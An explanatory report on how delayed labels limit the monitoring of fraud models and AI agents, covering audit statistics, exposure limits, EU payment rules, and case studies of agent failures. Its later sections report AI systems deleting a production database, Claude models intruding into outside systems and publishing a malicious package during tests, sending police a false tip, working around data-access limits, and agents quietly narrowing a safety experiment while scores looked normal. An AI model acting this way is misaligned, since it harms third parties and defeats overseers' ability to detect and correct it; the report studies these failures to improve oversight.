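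The benefit of adding machine labels to true labels can be small. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* tests the combination on a language model that answers questions, with one true label and 15 machine labels at each step. The model's average error rate passed the limit at step 280. The alarm came at around step 500 with both kinds of label and 530 with true labels alone, so the machine labels saved about 30 human checks. When the most accurate judge supplied the machine labels, the alarm came at around step 450. The monitor still needs at least one fresh, randomly chosen true label at every step.

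According to *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026), most studies that apply this technique to AI evaluation assume a sampling plan that doesn't depend on earlier answers. Staff violate this assumption if they check a few payments and then look for more like the suspicious ones. Newer methods use the machine's uncertainty to choose which cases people check, and correct for that choice with the same 1/*π* weights as random release.

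If a manager recalculates an ordinary 95% range after each day's checks and stops as soon as it looks good, the range will miss the true error rate more than 5% of the time. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) is one of several recent papers that use ranges that remain valid however often someone recalculates them.

Rare errors remain hard to detect with any of these methods. Suppose a new kind of fraud makes up one in 5,000 payments and the machine labels all of it genuine. A random sample of 2,000 payments has a 67% chance of containing no example of it, in which case the correction cannot reveal it.

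## How much automation old evidence can justify

Whichever way a company looks for errors, some stay hidden for a while, and the model goes on making them in the meantime. Their number is a simple product:

errors made before discovery = decisions per day × error rate × days to discovery

If the model makes 10,000 decisions a day and 0.5% of them are wrong, it makes 50 errors a day. It will have made 4,500 errors if the company discovers the problem after 90 days, or 1,500 if the company compares cohorts at the same age and notices after 30 days. Automating twice as many decisions doubles both figures, so the same evidence may not be good enough to justify it.

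A company can respond by limiting the damage that undiscovered errors do, or by trying to show that there can't be many of them.

### Limiting the damage

Software companies often give a new release only a small part of the traffic at first. In an example from Google's *Canarying Releases*, a chapter on this practice, a faulty version fails on 20% of requests but receives only 5% of them, so the overall error rate is 1%. A fraud team that handles 10,000 payments a day could likewise let a new model decide 5% of them. At an error rate of 0.5%, the model would make 225 errors in 90 days, compared with 4,500 if it decided every payment.

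Failed requests show up at once, so engineers can quickly expand a release that works. Google warns that other measures need more time to give a clear signal, and fraud labels are an extreme case. If each stage has to last 90 days, going from 5% of payments to 20%, then 50%, then all of them takes nine months. Google also strongly advises testing only one release at a time, but a company that retrains its model every month can't do that with 90-day stages.

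A hold delays the payment itself, so errors found quickly do no harm. The Reserve Bank of India's *Exploring safeguards in digital payments to curb frauds* (2026) proposes a one-hour delay for transfers above ₹10,000 between accounts, during which the payer could cancel. Payments above that amount make up about 45% of reported fraud cases but 98.5% of their value, so the delay would cover nearly all the money at risk without slowing small payments. Payers could exempt a payment they consider urgent, and the bank expects some fraudsters to talk their victims into doing so. In the UK, according to the Financial Conduct Authority, payment companies can delay a transfer by up to four business days if they have reasonable grounds to suspect fraud.

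Someone may realize within an hour that a caller was lying, but the owner of a stolen card number may not look at the statement for weeks. A platform that pays sellers can hold their money longer to allow for such delays. Stripe lets platforms keep funds from each transaction in reserve until there has been time to investigate possible fraud, though honest sellers then have to wait too.

A spending limit on each payment caps the loss from that payment, but it does little to limit the total loss when many payments go wrong together. *The Irreversibility Budget* (Mohammadi and Bindschaedler, 2026) simulated fifty AI purchasing agents that could each place orders of up to $50,000, for a company willing to risk $250,000 in total. A price alert made all the agents more likely to buy at the same time. Every order was within its limit, but the company's exposure averaged 2.4 times the total it was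 willing to risk. With a thousand agents, it was 48 times that total.

A limit on total exposure works best if the company counts each order against it before placing the order. When Mohammadi and Bindschaedler charged every order to a shared budget in advance, all 300 runs stayed within the limit, but only 14% of the orders during the rush went through. When they instead stopped all purchases once observed losses reached the limit, exposure ended at 1.03 times the limit if losses were visible immediately, and at 2.2 times if they became visible after a delay of 50 steps in a 1,000-step simulation.

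Label delay makes a limit on observed fraud much weaker. Suppose every label arrives 90 days after the decision and the model makes 50 errors a day. A company that plans to stop at 500 reported errors will stop on day 100, by which time the model will have made 5,000. The company would do better to limit the total value of the automatic approvals whose outcomes it doesn't know yet.

Reversing a fraudulent transfer repairs the damage after the fraud is discovered. *Domestic Financial Fraud Kill Chain (D-FFKC) Process*, a fact sheet from the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center, reports that the center's recovery team froze $507 million of the $833 million lost in 3,574 US cases in 2025, or 61%. The team takes only cases that meet its criteria, and frozen money has not yet been returned to its owner. The Reserve Bank of India describes recovery rates for Indian transfers as low.

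Some actions can't be fully reversed. *Can You Undo It?* (2026) classifies the actions of AI agents by how far someone can undo them. It notes that people may remember a public message after its author deletes it. Restoring an old copy of a file can also erase a colleague's later work. A shop that wrongly turned away a customer can apologize, but the customer may have bought the headphones elsewhere.

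The table applies these measures to the original example, with a loss of €240 per error. It assumes that a hold would reveal a fifth of the errors in time, and it uses the FBI team's figure of 61% for recovery.

| Measure | Errors in 90 days | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4,500 | €1,080,000 |
| Let the model decide only 5% of payments | 225 | €54,000 |
| Hold every payment for a while | 3,600 | €864,000 |
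| Automatically approve only payments of up to €100 | Up to 4,500 | At most €450,000 |
| Recover 61% of the money | 4,500 | €421,200 |

If the true error rate is 2% instead of 0.5%, all these figures are four times as high, and the company still has to wait for labels to find out.

### Permission based on last quarter's fraud

European payment law lets companies use old evidence to justify relaxing a check. Customers who pay online normally have to prove their identity in two ways, for example with a password and a code sent to their phone. *Exemptions from Strong Customer Authentication*, a chapter of the EU's technical standards for payments, lets a company skip this for payments that look low-risk. Among other conditions, the company's fraud rate for that type of payment must be no higher than a reference rate. The company calculates its rate by value over 90 days and counts fraud "whether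 the funds have been recovered or not".

The European Banking Authority (EBA) interprets this as one calculation per calendar quarter. A company whose fraud rate is above the reference rate must tell its regulator immediately, but it loses the exemption only after two consecutive quarters above that rate. If fraud jumps on 1 January, the company can keep skipping the check until the second quarter's figure is ready in July. A company that has lost the exemption can use it again after one quarter at or below the reference rate.

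Late labels can make these figures too low. A national authority warned the EBA that frauds registered after the end of a quarter might never count towards any quarter. The EBA answered that companies must count frauds by the date of the payment and reassess a past quarter when more of its frauds come to light (covered in Vixio's *EBA's Latest Q&As Offer Increased Clarity On PSD2 Implementation*, October 2024). If labels arrived at Ant International's pace, a calculation on the day after the quarter ended would leave out about a third of the frauds. A company could therefore regain the exemption because of a figure that later proves too low.

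Even a complete figure describes last quarter's payments, and the calculation makes no deduction for their age.

### What old audits can't prove

In *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?*, Jie Deng of Tongji University makes such a deduction for a fraud model with two thresholds. The system approves payments that score at or below the lower threshold, blocks those at or above the upper one, and leaves the rest to an analyst. An approval is an error if the payment was fraudulent, and a block is an error if it was genuine. The company sets a limit for each error rate, such as 2% for approvals and 5% for blocks. It automates an action only where the evidence shows that the error rate is within the limit, and analysts handle everything else.

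The evidence comes from random audits in which every payment is equally likely to be chosen, and each label arrives after a fixed delay. An audit adds no work if an analyst was going to check the payment anyway, but auditing an automatic decision takes up an analyst's time. The company uses that time immediately but can use the result only once the label arrives.

Deng proves that such audits, however numerous, can't guarantee anything about today's error rate unless the company also assumes a limit on how fast risk changes. When the system approves payments today, the company knows their details and scores, which ones it has picked for an audit, and every label that has arrived so far. These records would be the same whether every payment approved today were genuine or every one were fraudulent, because they don't yet include today's outcomes. The company would make the same decisions in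 both cases, but its error rate would be zero in the first and 100% in the second. No calculation from those records can therefore guarantee a rate below 2%, or below any other limit short of 100%.

A company can rule out that every payment approved today is fraudulent only if it believes that fraud can't have changed that much since the payments behind its latest labels. Nobody seriously expects every payment to be fraudulent, but ruling it out still requires a reason for that belief besides the labels themselves.

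### Charging for the age of evidence

Deng's rule makes the company state this belief as a number. The company may automate an action if

statistical upper bound + allowed change per period × mean age of the evidence ≤ risk limit

The upper bound allows for sampling error in the audits. The second term allows for a possible rise in risk since the audited payments took place, and it grows as the evidence ages. The company has to choose the allowed change before it sees the audit results, because otherwise it could pick a value that permits the automation.

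Deng gives a worked record from IEEE-CIS, the public dataset of online payments that Solozobov also used. On the first day of the test, 6,643 audits of payments scoring up to 0.0373 had labels, and 85 of these payments were frauds. That is 1.28%, but the upper bound is 1.906%. With *n* audits of which a share *q* found fraud, the bound is the value of *p* above *q* for which

*n* × [*q* ln(*q*/*p*) + (1 − *q*) ln((1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*))] = ln(1/*δ*)

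Here *δ* is the accepted chance that the bound is too low. An ordinary 95% upper limit for 85 frauds in 6,643 audits would be about 1.5%. Deng's bound is higher because the company repeatedly tests 40 thresholds for approval and 40 for blocking, and some would pass by luck if each test had a 5% chance of being wrong. Deng therefore divides the 5% among all the tests. On the first day, each threshold gets 6 × 0.05 / (π² × 40 × 2), or 0.038%, which gives the bound of 1.906%. Each later day gets a smaller share, so on the hundredth day the same 85 frauds in 6,643 audits would give a bound of about 2.26%, and the threshold would fail.

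The risk limit was 2% and the mean age of the evidence was 15.21 days, so the decision depends on the allowed change as follows:

| Allowed rise per day, in percentage points | Rise over 15.21 days | Bound plus rise | Automatic approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.906% | Yes |
| 0.005 | 0.076 | 1.982% | Yes |
| 0.01 | 0.152 | 2.058% | No |
| 0.05 | 0.761 | 2.667% | No |

The company could allow at most (2 − 1.906) / 15.21, or about 0.006 percentage points a day, which is less than 0.2 points a month.

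The threshold passed because Deng's record makes no allowance for change. The system approved 2,777 of the day's 3,267 payments and left 490 to analysts, who also audited 308 of the automatic approvals. In total, the analysts reviewed 798 payments, or 24.4%. Of the automatic approvals, 41 (1.48%) turned out to be fraudulent, which the company could not have known on the day.

The margin is so narrow partly because the company automates as much as it can. It picks the highest approval threshold that passes, which often barely passes. With a larger allowance, it could switch to a lower threshold and approve fewer, safer payments.

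The evidence was about 15 days old on average, even though labels took only three days, because the company pooled audits from roughly 25 days. A longer period supplies more audits, which lowers the bound, but it also makes the evidence older. If labels had taken 90 days, the mean age would have been about 102 days, and the same audits would have allowed for a rise of only 0.0009 percentage points a day.

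Solozobov also counts the age of evidence against it, using a quality score that falls while labels are outstanding. After 60 days, the score was 0.418 in a simulation without drift and 0.242 in one with concept drift. Solozobov leaves each company to decide what score is too low to continue, whereas Deng's rule gives a yes or no for each threshold.

### Results on four datasets

Deng tested the rule on payments whose labels were already known, hiding each label until a simulated audit and delay made it available. The table shows the results when the company made no allowance for changes in risk.

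| | IEEE-CIS | ULB | Elliptic++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Online payments | European card payments | Bitcoin transactions |
| Length of a period | One day | One hour | One time step in the dataset |
| Limit on fraud among approvals | 2% | 0.1% | 2% |
| Share decided automatically | 84.4% | 67.4% | 81.3% |
| Share that analysts reviewed | 24.1% | 46.0% | 43.1% |
| Fraud among automatic approvals | 1.38% | 0.013% | 1.93% |

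The shares add up to more than 100% because analysts also audit some automatic decisions. Average fraud stayed within the limits, but the Elliptic++ error rates exceeded their limits in about a fifth of individual time steps. The limits apply to the number of frauds, not their value. In the ULB data, the fraud rate among automatic approvals was about three times as high by value as by number.

Automatic blocking passed the test only on Elliptic++. On both sets of card payments, analysts would have had to decide on every high-scoring payment, which is impractical for a system like Ant International's that must respond within 250 milliseconds.

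Longer delays sharply reduced automation. When 10% of the ULB payments were audited, the evidence supported automation 25.4% of the time if labels arrived immediately and 2.9% of the time if they arrived seven hours later. When 20% of the Elliptic++ transactions were audited, a delay of seven time steps cut the share decided automatically from 75.3% to 42.4%.

More audits reduced analysts' work only up to a point. On IEEE-CIS with a three-day delay, analysts reviewed 27.0% of payments when the company audited 5%, 23.2% when it audited 10%, 29.5% at 20%, and 37.6% at 30%. The company needs enough audits to justify automating many payments, but beyond that, analysts spend their time checking automatic decisions that already had enough support.

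The allowance for change had the largest effect. Deng expresses it as a percentage of the risk limit, so an allowance of 0.5% with a 2% limit is 0.01 percentage points per period. The table shows the share of cases decided automatically at each allowance. The last row is for BAF, a synthetic dataset of bank account applications with one-month periods.

| Allowed change per period | 0% | 0.5% | 1% | 2.5% | 5% | 10% |
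|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IEEE-CIS | 84.4% | 71.1% | 53.0% | 5.4% | 0% | 0% |
| ULB | 67.4% | 56.5% | 40.5% | 5.4% | 0.3% | 0% |
| Elliptic++ | 81.3% | 77.9% | 73.8% | 59.5% | 26.9% | 0% |
| BAF | 99.3% | 99.3% | 99.3% | 99.3% | 99.3% | 99.2% |

Deng had specified in advance that BAF should also reach zero automation at 10%, but it did not in any of the ten runs. The age of the evidence explains most of the difference. In the IEEE-CIS record, an allowance of 10% of the limit per day over 15.21 days would use up 152% of the limit, so no threshold could pass. The BAF evidence was only one period old, so the same allowance used up 10% of the limit, and the audits left room for at least 71%. A rule such as "stop automating if risk could change by 10% per period" is therefore meaningless without the length of a period and the age of the evidence.

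### The cost of a wrong allowance

If the company underestimates how fast risk can change, the limit it can guarantee rises by the size of the underestimate multiplied by the age of the evidence. For example, if it allows for no change when risk could have risen by 0.05 percentage points a day, and its evidence is 15.21 days old, it can guarantee a limit of only 2.76% instead of 2%.

Deng also simulated cases in which the current error rate was 5% above the limit, so the company should not have automated. The table gives the worst result for each allowance.

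| Allowance, as a share of the correct one | Unsafe automation that passed the test |
|---|---|
| 0% | 99.96% |
| 50% | 60.59% |
| 100% | 4.06% |
| 150% | 0.045% |

More audits don't help here, and can make things worse. Suppose the limit is 2% and fraud among automatic approvals has risen from 1.1% to 2.1% since the audited payments. With few audits, the upper bound might still be above 2%, so the company would leave the payments to analysts. With many audits, the bound falls towards 1.1%, and a company that assumes the fraud rate hasn't changed will almost certainly automate.

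Setting the allowance too high is safe, but it makes the company less likely to automate when automation is safe. At 150% of the correct value, the chance of automating in that case fell from 29.5% to 1.2%.

Deng could not find the right value from past data. The earlier periods of the three real datasets contained so few audits that the possible rise from one period to the next was typically 8 to 16 times the risk limit. Deng attributes this to the missing audits and does not take it as evidence that fraud was changing that fast.

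According to the EBA and European Central Bank's *2025 Report on Payment Fraud* (2025), card fraud in Europe was between 0.026% and 0.034% of the value of payments in every half-year from 2022 to 2024. Those figures are Europe-wide averages, and fraud at a single company can change much faster. In the production data behind *SR-Fraud* (2026), the number of frauds rose from 90 to 235 in one week. *When Graph Structure Becomes a Liability* (2026) used the same Bitcoin labels as Deng and found that the illicit share of labelled transactions rose from 1.9% to 8.0% between two consecutive time steps, and later fell from 11.1% to 1.8%.

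These figures cover all transactions, and a model might catch much of a sudden increase in fraud. The allowance has to cover only the frauds that get low scores, which are the ones a company knows least about.

The experiments don't show that Deng's rule would prevent harm in practice. Both the audits and the delays were simulated, with no analysts involved, and the ULB data covers only two days. The delays were also short compared with the months that disputes take. When Deng set the thresholds from earlier audits and never updated them, average fraud among approvals still stayed within the same limits on all three real datasets. Fraud in these datasets may not have changed enough to make old evidence unsafe to rely on.

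The proof doesn't depend on the simulations, and the arithmetic is useful even to a company that can't justify a precise allowance. If a manager thinks fraud among approvals could rise by one percentage point in two weeks, two-week-old audits can support a limit of 2% only if their upper bound is 1% or less. The threshold in Deng's record would fail, so the company would have to approve fewer payments automatically or get its audit results sooner.

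## How late the errors of AI agents come to light

A fraud team may need audit results sooner, but it knows roughly when its other labels will arrive, because card networks set deadlines for disputes and most people who lose a noticeable sum to a thief ask for it back. A company that uses AI agents often has no equivalent of the chargeback. An agent may change a database, fill in a form or send a message, and nobody has to check within 120 days whether it did the right thing.

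How soon a mistake comes to light depends on who or what can detect it. A failed test can reveal it at once, or a customer or another company may have a reason to complain. Some mistakes don't bother anyone enough to report them, and these are found only if someone happens to look.

### Who would notice

When a coding agent breaks a program, the program's tests may fail within minutes, which is faster than any fraud label except an investigator's call. But tests cover only what somebody thought to check. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent from the software company Lovable that wrote a login check backwards, so the check admitted the people it should have blocked. The publishing process didn't catch the mistake, and more than 170 applications went live with it. One of them exposed 18,697 user records.

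Even an immediate signal can come too late to prevent harm. In another of their cases, a coding agent deleted a company's production database and all its backups in about nine seconds. The label delay was close to zero, but the data had already been deleted when the error was discovered.

Complaints work best when the person harmed is the one who gave the agent its task. A journalist asked OpenAI's Operator agent to find cheap eggs in his neighborhood, and it bought a dozen for about $31 on his card. He could see the charge and knew which agent to blame. The gym member who lost a place on a waiting list because someone else's agent was trying out the booking system also had good reason to complain, but perhaps no way to tell that an agent was responsible.

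Other errors come to light only when a curious and well-informed reader notices them. The consulting firm Deloitte delivered a A$440,000 report to an Australian government department with academic references that an AI system had invented. An academic outside the firm spotted them after publication. In another case, a bot answered questions on Reddit for about a week. The people it talked to never identified it as a bot, and it collected hundreds of comments before an engineer did.

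### What the public record counts

Wang and colleagues collected 695 such incidents from two public databases, as they stood on 17 June 2026, and sorted them into 12 kinds of failure. They also recorded how independently each system worked. In "low autonomy" cases, a person was involved in each of the system's contributions. In "high autonomy" cases, the agent took the lead, and the person only delegated the task, approved proposals or watched.

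In their data, 54 of the 60 incidents in which a failure was visible but nobody had time to stop it, like the nine-second deletion, involved high autonomy. This figure doesn't show that people discover the errors of autonomous agents late. Errors that nobody noticed before they affected other people or later actions are a separate category. An incident can belong to both categories, and the percentages below are shares of all incidents in each column.

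| | Low autonomy | High autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| All incidents | 453 | 242 |
| Visible, but too late to stop | 6 (1%) | 54 (22%) |
| Unnoticed until it affected later actions or people | 114 (25%) | 38 (16%) |

The counts describe what journalists and others reported, not how often agents fail. Wang and colleagues therefore do not conclude that errors go unnoticed less often when agents work alone, although the last row, taken at face value, suggests this. The counts also have a bias that a fraud analyst would recognize. The high-autonomy incidents are mostly recent, so they resemble a young cohort, and errors from the same period that nobody has found yet are missing from the databases altogether.

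The category also doesn't show how long an error stayed hidden, so an error that spread for an hour counts the same as one that spread for a year. The databases omit other useful facts, including how many actions the agent took after the last human input.

The researchers estimated how many incidents their search had missed by randomly sampling 280 of the 2,775 database records it had passed over. They found 23 that belonged in the collection, all of which fitted the existing 12 categories. That implies about 230 missed incidents in total, so the 695 in the collection are probably about three quarters of the relevant cases in the two databases.

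### Months before anyone looked

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has published enough dates to show how long some errors went unnoticed. Four of the cases below are intrusions into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The prompts described the environment as a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it connected. In the other case, a model was doing example tasks on random web pages.

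| What the model did in 2026 | Date | Anthropic found it | Disclosure | Time until found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into an outside system | January | August | 9 September | 6 to 8 months |
| Claude Opus 4.7 entered a company's systems and reached a database | April or later | 24 July | 30 July | Up to 16 weeks |
| Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package and entered a security company's systems | April or later | 24 July | 30 July | Up to 16 weeks |
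| A research model broke into a company's application | April or later | 24 July | 30 July | Up to 16 weeks |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 sent police a false tip about a murder | 18 July | By about two months later | 9 October | About 2 months |

The delays had little to do with how hard the errors were to recognize. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped an isolated test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, which prompted Anthropic to search its own records for similar incidents. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the review began on 23 July, covered 141,006 test runs and by the next day had identified three intrusions from evidence that had been in the company's logs all along.

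The two affected organizations that Anthropic could reach by 30 July had not noticed anything. PyPI, the public registry for Python software, automatically removed the malicious package after about an hour, by which time 15 systems had run it. The removal limited the damage, but Anthropic learned of the upload only from its own review.

Anthropic found the January intrusion after staff came across a set of transcripts in August while preparing material for METR, an organization that evaluates AI models independently. Anthropic's first search, which relied on an AI agent, had missed them. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes the much wider search that followed. An initial scan of about 481 million transcripts picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, which Claude then reviewed. Claude found the same four intrusions and no others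 as serious. This is fairly reassuring about large intrusions, though it depends on an AI reviewer recognizing them in the transcripts.

Anthropic had monitored some high-risk tests as they ran, but it generally reviewed only a sample of test transcripts afterwards, as its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges. The three intrusions found in July took place in six of the 141,006 runs. A random 1% sample of the runs would have had about a 6% chance of including at least one of those six.

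Claude's false homicide tip went to the Philadelphia police, who had an obvious reason to object. Associated Press' *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) dates it to 18 July. The instructions ruled out logins, purchases and anything destructive, but not filling in forms. The model wrote that it might have seen someone matching the description near the scene, although the web page contained no description. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the police system flagged the message as spam, so nobody passed it on for investigation. The filter kept detectives from wasting time on the tip, but it probably also prevented a complaint from which Anthropic would have learned of the error. The police later called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

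Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) covers the tip along with cases in which Claude worked around limits on access to data or ran commands on other people's servers. The company says these had minimal real-world impact. All the dates in the table come from one company that searched its records and published what it found, so they can't show how long such errors usually go undetected.

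### When the monitor fails

Sometimes the system that should reveal an error has stopped working. The blog post *Anthropic's AI Risk Report* describes several such cases second-hand, drawing on Anthropic's August 2026 risk report.

In one case, a group of Claude agents was working on a safety experiment to find training data that looks harmless to monitors but makes a model misbehave. One agent wrote in the group's shared notebook that it would stop looking for new methods and only refine old ones, and other agents then did the same. The automatic scores still looked normal. Three days later, someone opened the notebook because progress seemed slow.

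Three days is short compared with another case in the post. From May 2025 to April 2026, a classifier meant to catch requests for help with biological weapons did not run on 133 million conversations with about 50,000 contractors. Someone had used a setting that turned off blocking for internal tests, and it also turned off the classifier's records. A company reading those records would have found no alarms, just as it would have if there had been no dangerous requests. Anthropic later searched the stored conversations and found no case in which the model had given an attacker useful help.

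That search was possible because the conversations still existed. In a third case, an agent outside the monitoring system deleted a large number of tasks. Staff knew what had happened, but because the relevant logs were missing, they could not tell whether the agent had misunderstood an instruction or ignored one.

### What silence is worth

If a payment draws no complaint for 120 days, it is very likely genuine. The earlier calculation of that probability depends on somebody eventually reporting every fraud. We cannot assume that somebody will eventually report every error an AI agent makes.

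Let *p* be the share of an agent's actions that are errors, and let *c* be the share of those errors that somebody will eventually report. Suppose again that reports arrive at rate *r* per day. After *e* days, the share of errors still unreported is

*u* = 1 − *c* + *c*·exp(−*re*)

The first part, 1 − *c*, never shrinks. The chance that an unreported action is an error is then

*p*·*u* / (1 − *p* + *p*·*u*)

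With *p* = 2% and an average reporting delay of 30 days, as in the earlier example, the results are as follows:

| Errors that somebody will eventually report | Chance of error after 30 days of silence | After 120 days | However long the silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.75% | 0.04% | 0% |
| 90% | 0.87% | 0.24% | 0.20% |
| 50% | 1.38% | 1.03% | 1.01% |
| 10% | 1.88% | 1.81% | 1.80% |

If people report only a tenth of the errors, four months without a report lowers the chance that an action was wrong from 2% to 1.81%. A company that treated every old, undisputed action as correct would be wrong almost as often as if it had done so on the first day. The maturity curve wouldn't reveal the problem, because 98% of the eventual reports would have arrived by day 120 and the cohort would look mature.

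The company can't work out *c* from its complaints, because they don't include the errors that nobody reports. It would itself have to check some of the actions that drew no complaint.

### Eight weeks with one assistant

The closest thing to a maturity curve for agents comes from a single personal assistant. Wu (2026), in *When Errors Become Narratives*, documents 22 failures between 9 April and 2 June 2026 in a system that runs about 40 scheduled jobs and sends its owner summaries and analyses by chat message. Each failure reached the live system and went on for a time while every automatic indicator looked normal. Wu calls these silent failures and puts their duration at between 13 hours and 60 days. Some examples:

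| Duration | What went wrong |
|---|---|
| 13 hours | The assistant's reply to every message arrived empty |
| 5 days | A component couldn't find a file and carried on without its filter |
| 7 days | A monitoring script crashed, and nothing was monitoring the script |
| Weeks | A weekly review contained leftover headings instead of content, and its status file recorded success |
| 60 days | Backups to an external disk failed |

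The 13-hour failure began when the agent saved a note that a task was complete and happened to give it a file name the system reserved for a special instruction. That instruction told the model to reply with a bare acknowledgment if nothing needed attention. Another component deleted such acknowledgments before sending messages, so the user got no replies even though each part worked as its designers intended.

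The 60 days include time after the problem was discovered. Wu describes several weeks of investigation in which six explanations for the failed backups turned out to be wrong. The investigation took so long partly because the operating system was also blocking the diagnostic tools, which returned empty results that the diagnostic process recorded as normal.

Another reason this collection probably understates delays is that the assistant had been running only since early March, so no failure could have stayed hidden for more than about three months. Wu points out that failures still hidden at the end of the study are missing. Measuring fraud delays only on recent payments understates them in the same way.

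About 70% of the failures came to light because a person noticed something odd in the assistant's output, such as a shallow summary or the absence of the previous day's analysis. The system had 4,286 software tests and 827 automatic checks at the end of the study, but tests caught almost none of these failures, partly because Wu collected only failures that the tests had missed. Wu also says that the owner may be unusually attentive. If nobody read the records an agent updates, its failures couldn't be labelled this way.

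Four of the failures would have been hard to spot even for a careful reader. In one, a fault put error messages where the assistant expected news. The language model turned them into a confident analysis of a crisis at Hugging Face that had not happened, and the system delivered it as a routine digest. A missed fraud leaves the payment record unchanged, but this error produced a false explanation that made the output look normal.

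Wu then asked whether the system's own audit could have prevented the first 15 failures. The audit runs prewritten checks every day, so it differs from a random review of the agent's actions.

| Question about the 15 failures | Number |
|---|---|
| Could the audit have fully caught it beforehand? | 0 |
| Could it have given a partial warning? | 2 |
| Would the checks added afterwards at least half block a repeat? | 13 |

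In 12 of the 15 cases, nobody had thought to check for that kind of problem. Wu concludes that such audits are good at stopping known failures from returning and poor at predicting new ones. The conclusion is plausible, but both main figures need some care. A failure that the audit caught in time would never have entered the collection, so the zero is weak evidence of how many failures the audit prevented. The 13 is a judgment about the new checks by the people who wrote them, with help from an AI assistant, not a count of repeats the checks stopped. Elsewhere, Wu does report that problems have not recurred once an automatic scan for them was in place.

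A fraud team has the same experience with blocking rules, which stop the scheme that prompted them but miss the next one. The difference is that the fraud team eventually learns about the next scheme from chargebacks.

### When the agent does the shopping

Unwanted purchases are the agent errors most similar to card fraud, because the customer can dispute the charge. A Mastercard spokesperson told the trade publication Payments Dive that customers should expect the same dispute resolution whether a person or an agent pays. These errors will therefore receive labels, although it is less clear what the labels will mean.

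Suppose a customer asks an agent to buy headphones for no more than €100, and it buys a €240 pair. The customer gave the agent access to the card, but disputes the payment as unauthorized because the agent broke its instructions.

US law may treat an agent's mistaken payment as authorized. The law firm Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026) explains that under Regulation E, an electronic transfer from a consumer's account is presumed authorized if the consumer gave an agent the credentials to make payments, even if the agent goes beyond what the consumer intended. For credit cards, the test under Regulation Z is whether whoever made the payment had actual, implied or apparent authority, which arguably also covers an agent that oversteps. Credit card customers also have some separate rights to dispute purchases of goods. The same mistake could therefore be labeled differently depending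 on whether the agent used a debit or credit card.

The bank will also struggle to establish the facts. Panelists at a banking conference in November 2026 discussed how a bank might see what an agent spent but not what the shopper had authorized (PYMNTS, *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers' Instructions*, 2026). In the example, the bank's record shows €240 and the name of a shop, but not the €100 limit. The company that runs the agent may have the limit in its logs, but the customer sends the dispute to the bank.

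On 25 November, the e-commerce company Shopify announced that it now gives merchants more evidence to dispute chargebacks on orders placed by agents, according to PYMNTS's *Shopify Gives Merchants Proof to Fight Agentic Order Chargebacks* (2026). Evidence that the customer's own agent placed an order could help a shop show that no thief was involved, but it wouldn't show whether the agent had kept to its budget.

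A single label can't answer everybody's question about the headphones:

| Question | Who needs the answer | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Did a thief use the card? | The fraud team | No |
| Was the payment authorized in law? | The bank and the shop | Perhaps |
| Did the agent follow its instructions? | The agent's developer | No |

If the payment is recorded as fraud, a model trained on that label learns to associate a real customer's agent with fraud. If the shop wins the dispute and the payment is recorded as genuine, the developer may never learn that the agent overspent. Chargebacks911, which sells dispute services and so has an interest in the matter, argues that existing chargeback rules were not built for such cases (The Paypers' *Chargebacks911 warns of dispute risk gap in agentic payments*).

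The number of disputes will also depend on who bears the loss. American Express has promised to cover mistaken purchases by agents registered on its network, which gives its customers a reason to report them. In November, Wells Fargo updated its terms to tell customers that they are responsible for what their agents do with their money (PYMNTS's *Wells Fargo Tells Customers They Are Responsible for AI Agents* (2026)). A New York enforcement attorney on the November panel wanted AI providers to pay when their software exceeds its instructions. At a congressional hearing on 2 December, lawmakers pressed witnesses on who should bear the loss, and the payment technology company FIS pointed them to existing payment rules (PYMNTS's *FIS and Adyen Press Congress on AI Liability and Scam Warnings* (2026)).

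Suppose AI agents make 1,000 wrong purchases for the customers of each of two banks, and only the first bank offers refunds. If 80% of customers complain when they expect a refund and 20% when they don't, the first bank will record 800 disputes and the second 200, although the agents are equally bad. If the second bank later starts offering refunds, its disputes will quadruple even though the agents make no more mistakes than before.

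## Whether auditing fast agents after the fact is enough

A company can audit its agents after the fact by recording what they do and reviewing the record later, so it doesn't have to rely on complaints to find their mistakes. The alternative is to check actions before they take effect, but this slows the agents down and may need a person's approval.

### The case for checking afterwards

Card payments are the obvious precedent for auditing after the fact. Banks approve them within a fraction of a second and correct mistakes over the following months. Some fraud gets through, but each wrong payment costs a known amount, and the cardholder can dispute it to recover the money. Phoning every cardholder before every purchase would prevent more fraud, but few people would want a card that required it.

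An agent can also leave better evidence than a card payment does. For the headphones purchase, its log can contain the customer's €100 limit, the shops it visited and the order it placed.

Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Agents*, set out what such a log needs. Their example is an office agent that looks up customer records and sends an email. The next day, the recipient reports that the email disclosed private information. They argue that an auditor can reach a sound verdict only if the log meets five conditions:

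| Condition | Question it answers | Example of a log that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability | What happened? | It lists a database query but not what the agent asked for or received |
| Lifecycle coverage | In what context? | It omits that a safety check blocked the agent's first attempt |
| Policy checkability | Did the agent follow the rules? | It has no field for a required approval |
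| Responsibility attribution | Who was responsible? | It names the agent that acted but not the one that gave it the task |
| Evidence integrity | Can the auditor trust the log? | Someone could have edited it without leaving a trace |

A long log can still fail the third condition. Nian and colleagues prove that nobody can tell from a log whether the agent followed a rule if the relevant entries all leave out a detail the rule depends on. For example, if the log records every click in the headphones purchase but not the €100 limit, an auditor can't tell from it that the agent overspent.

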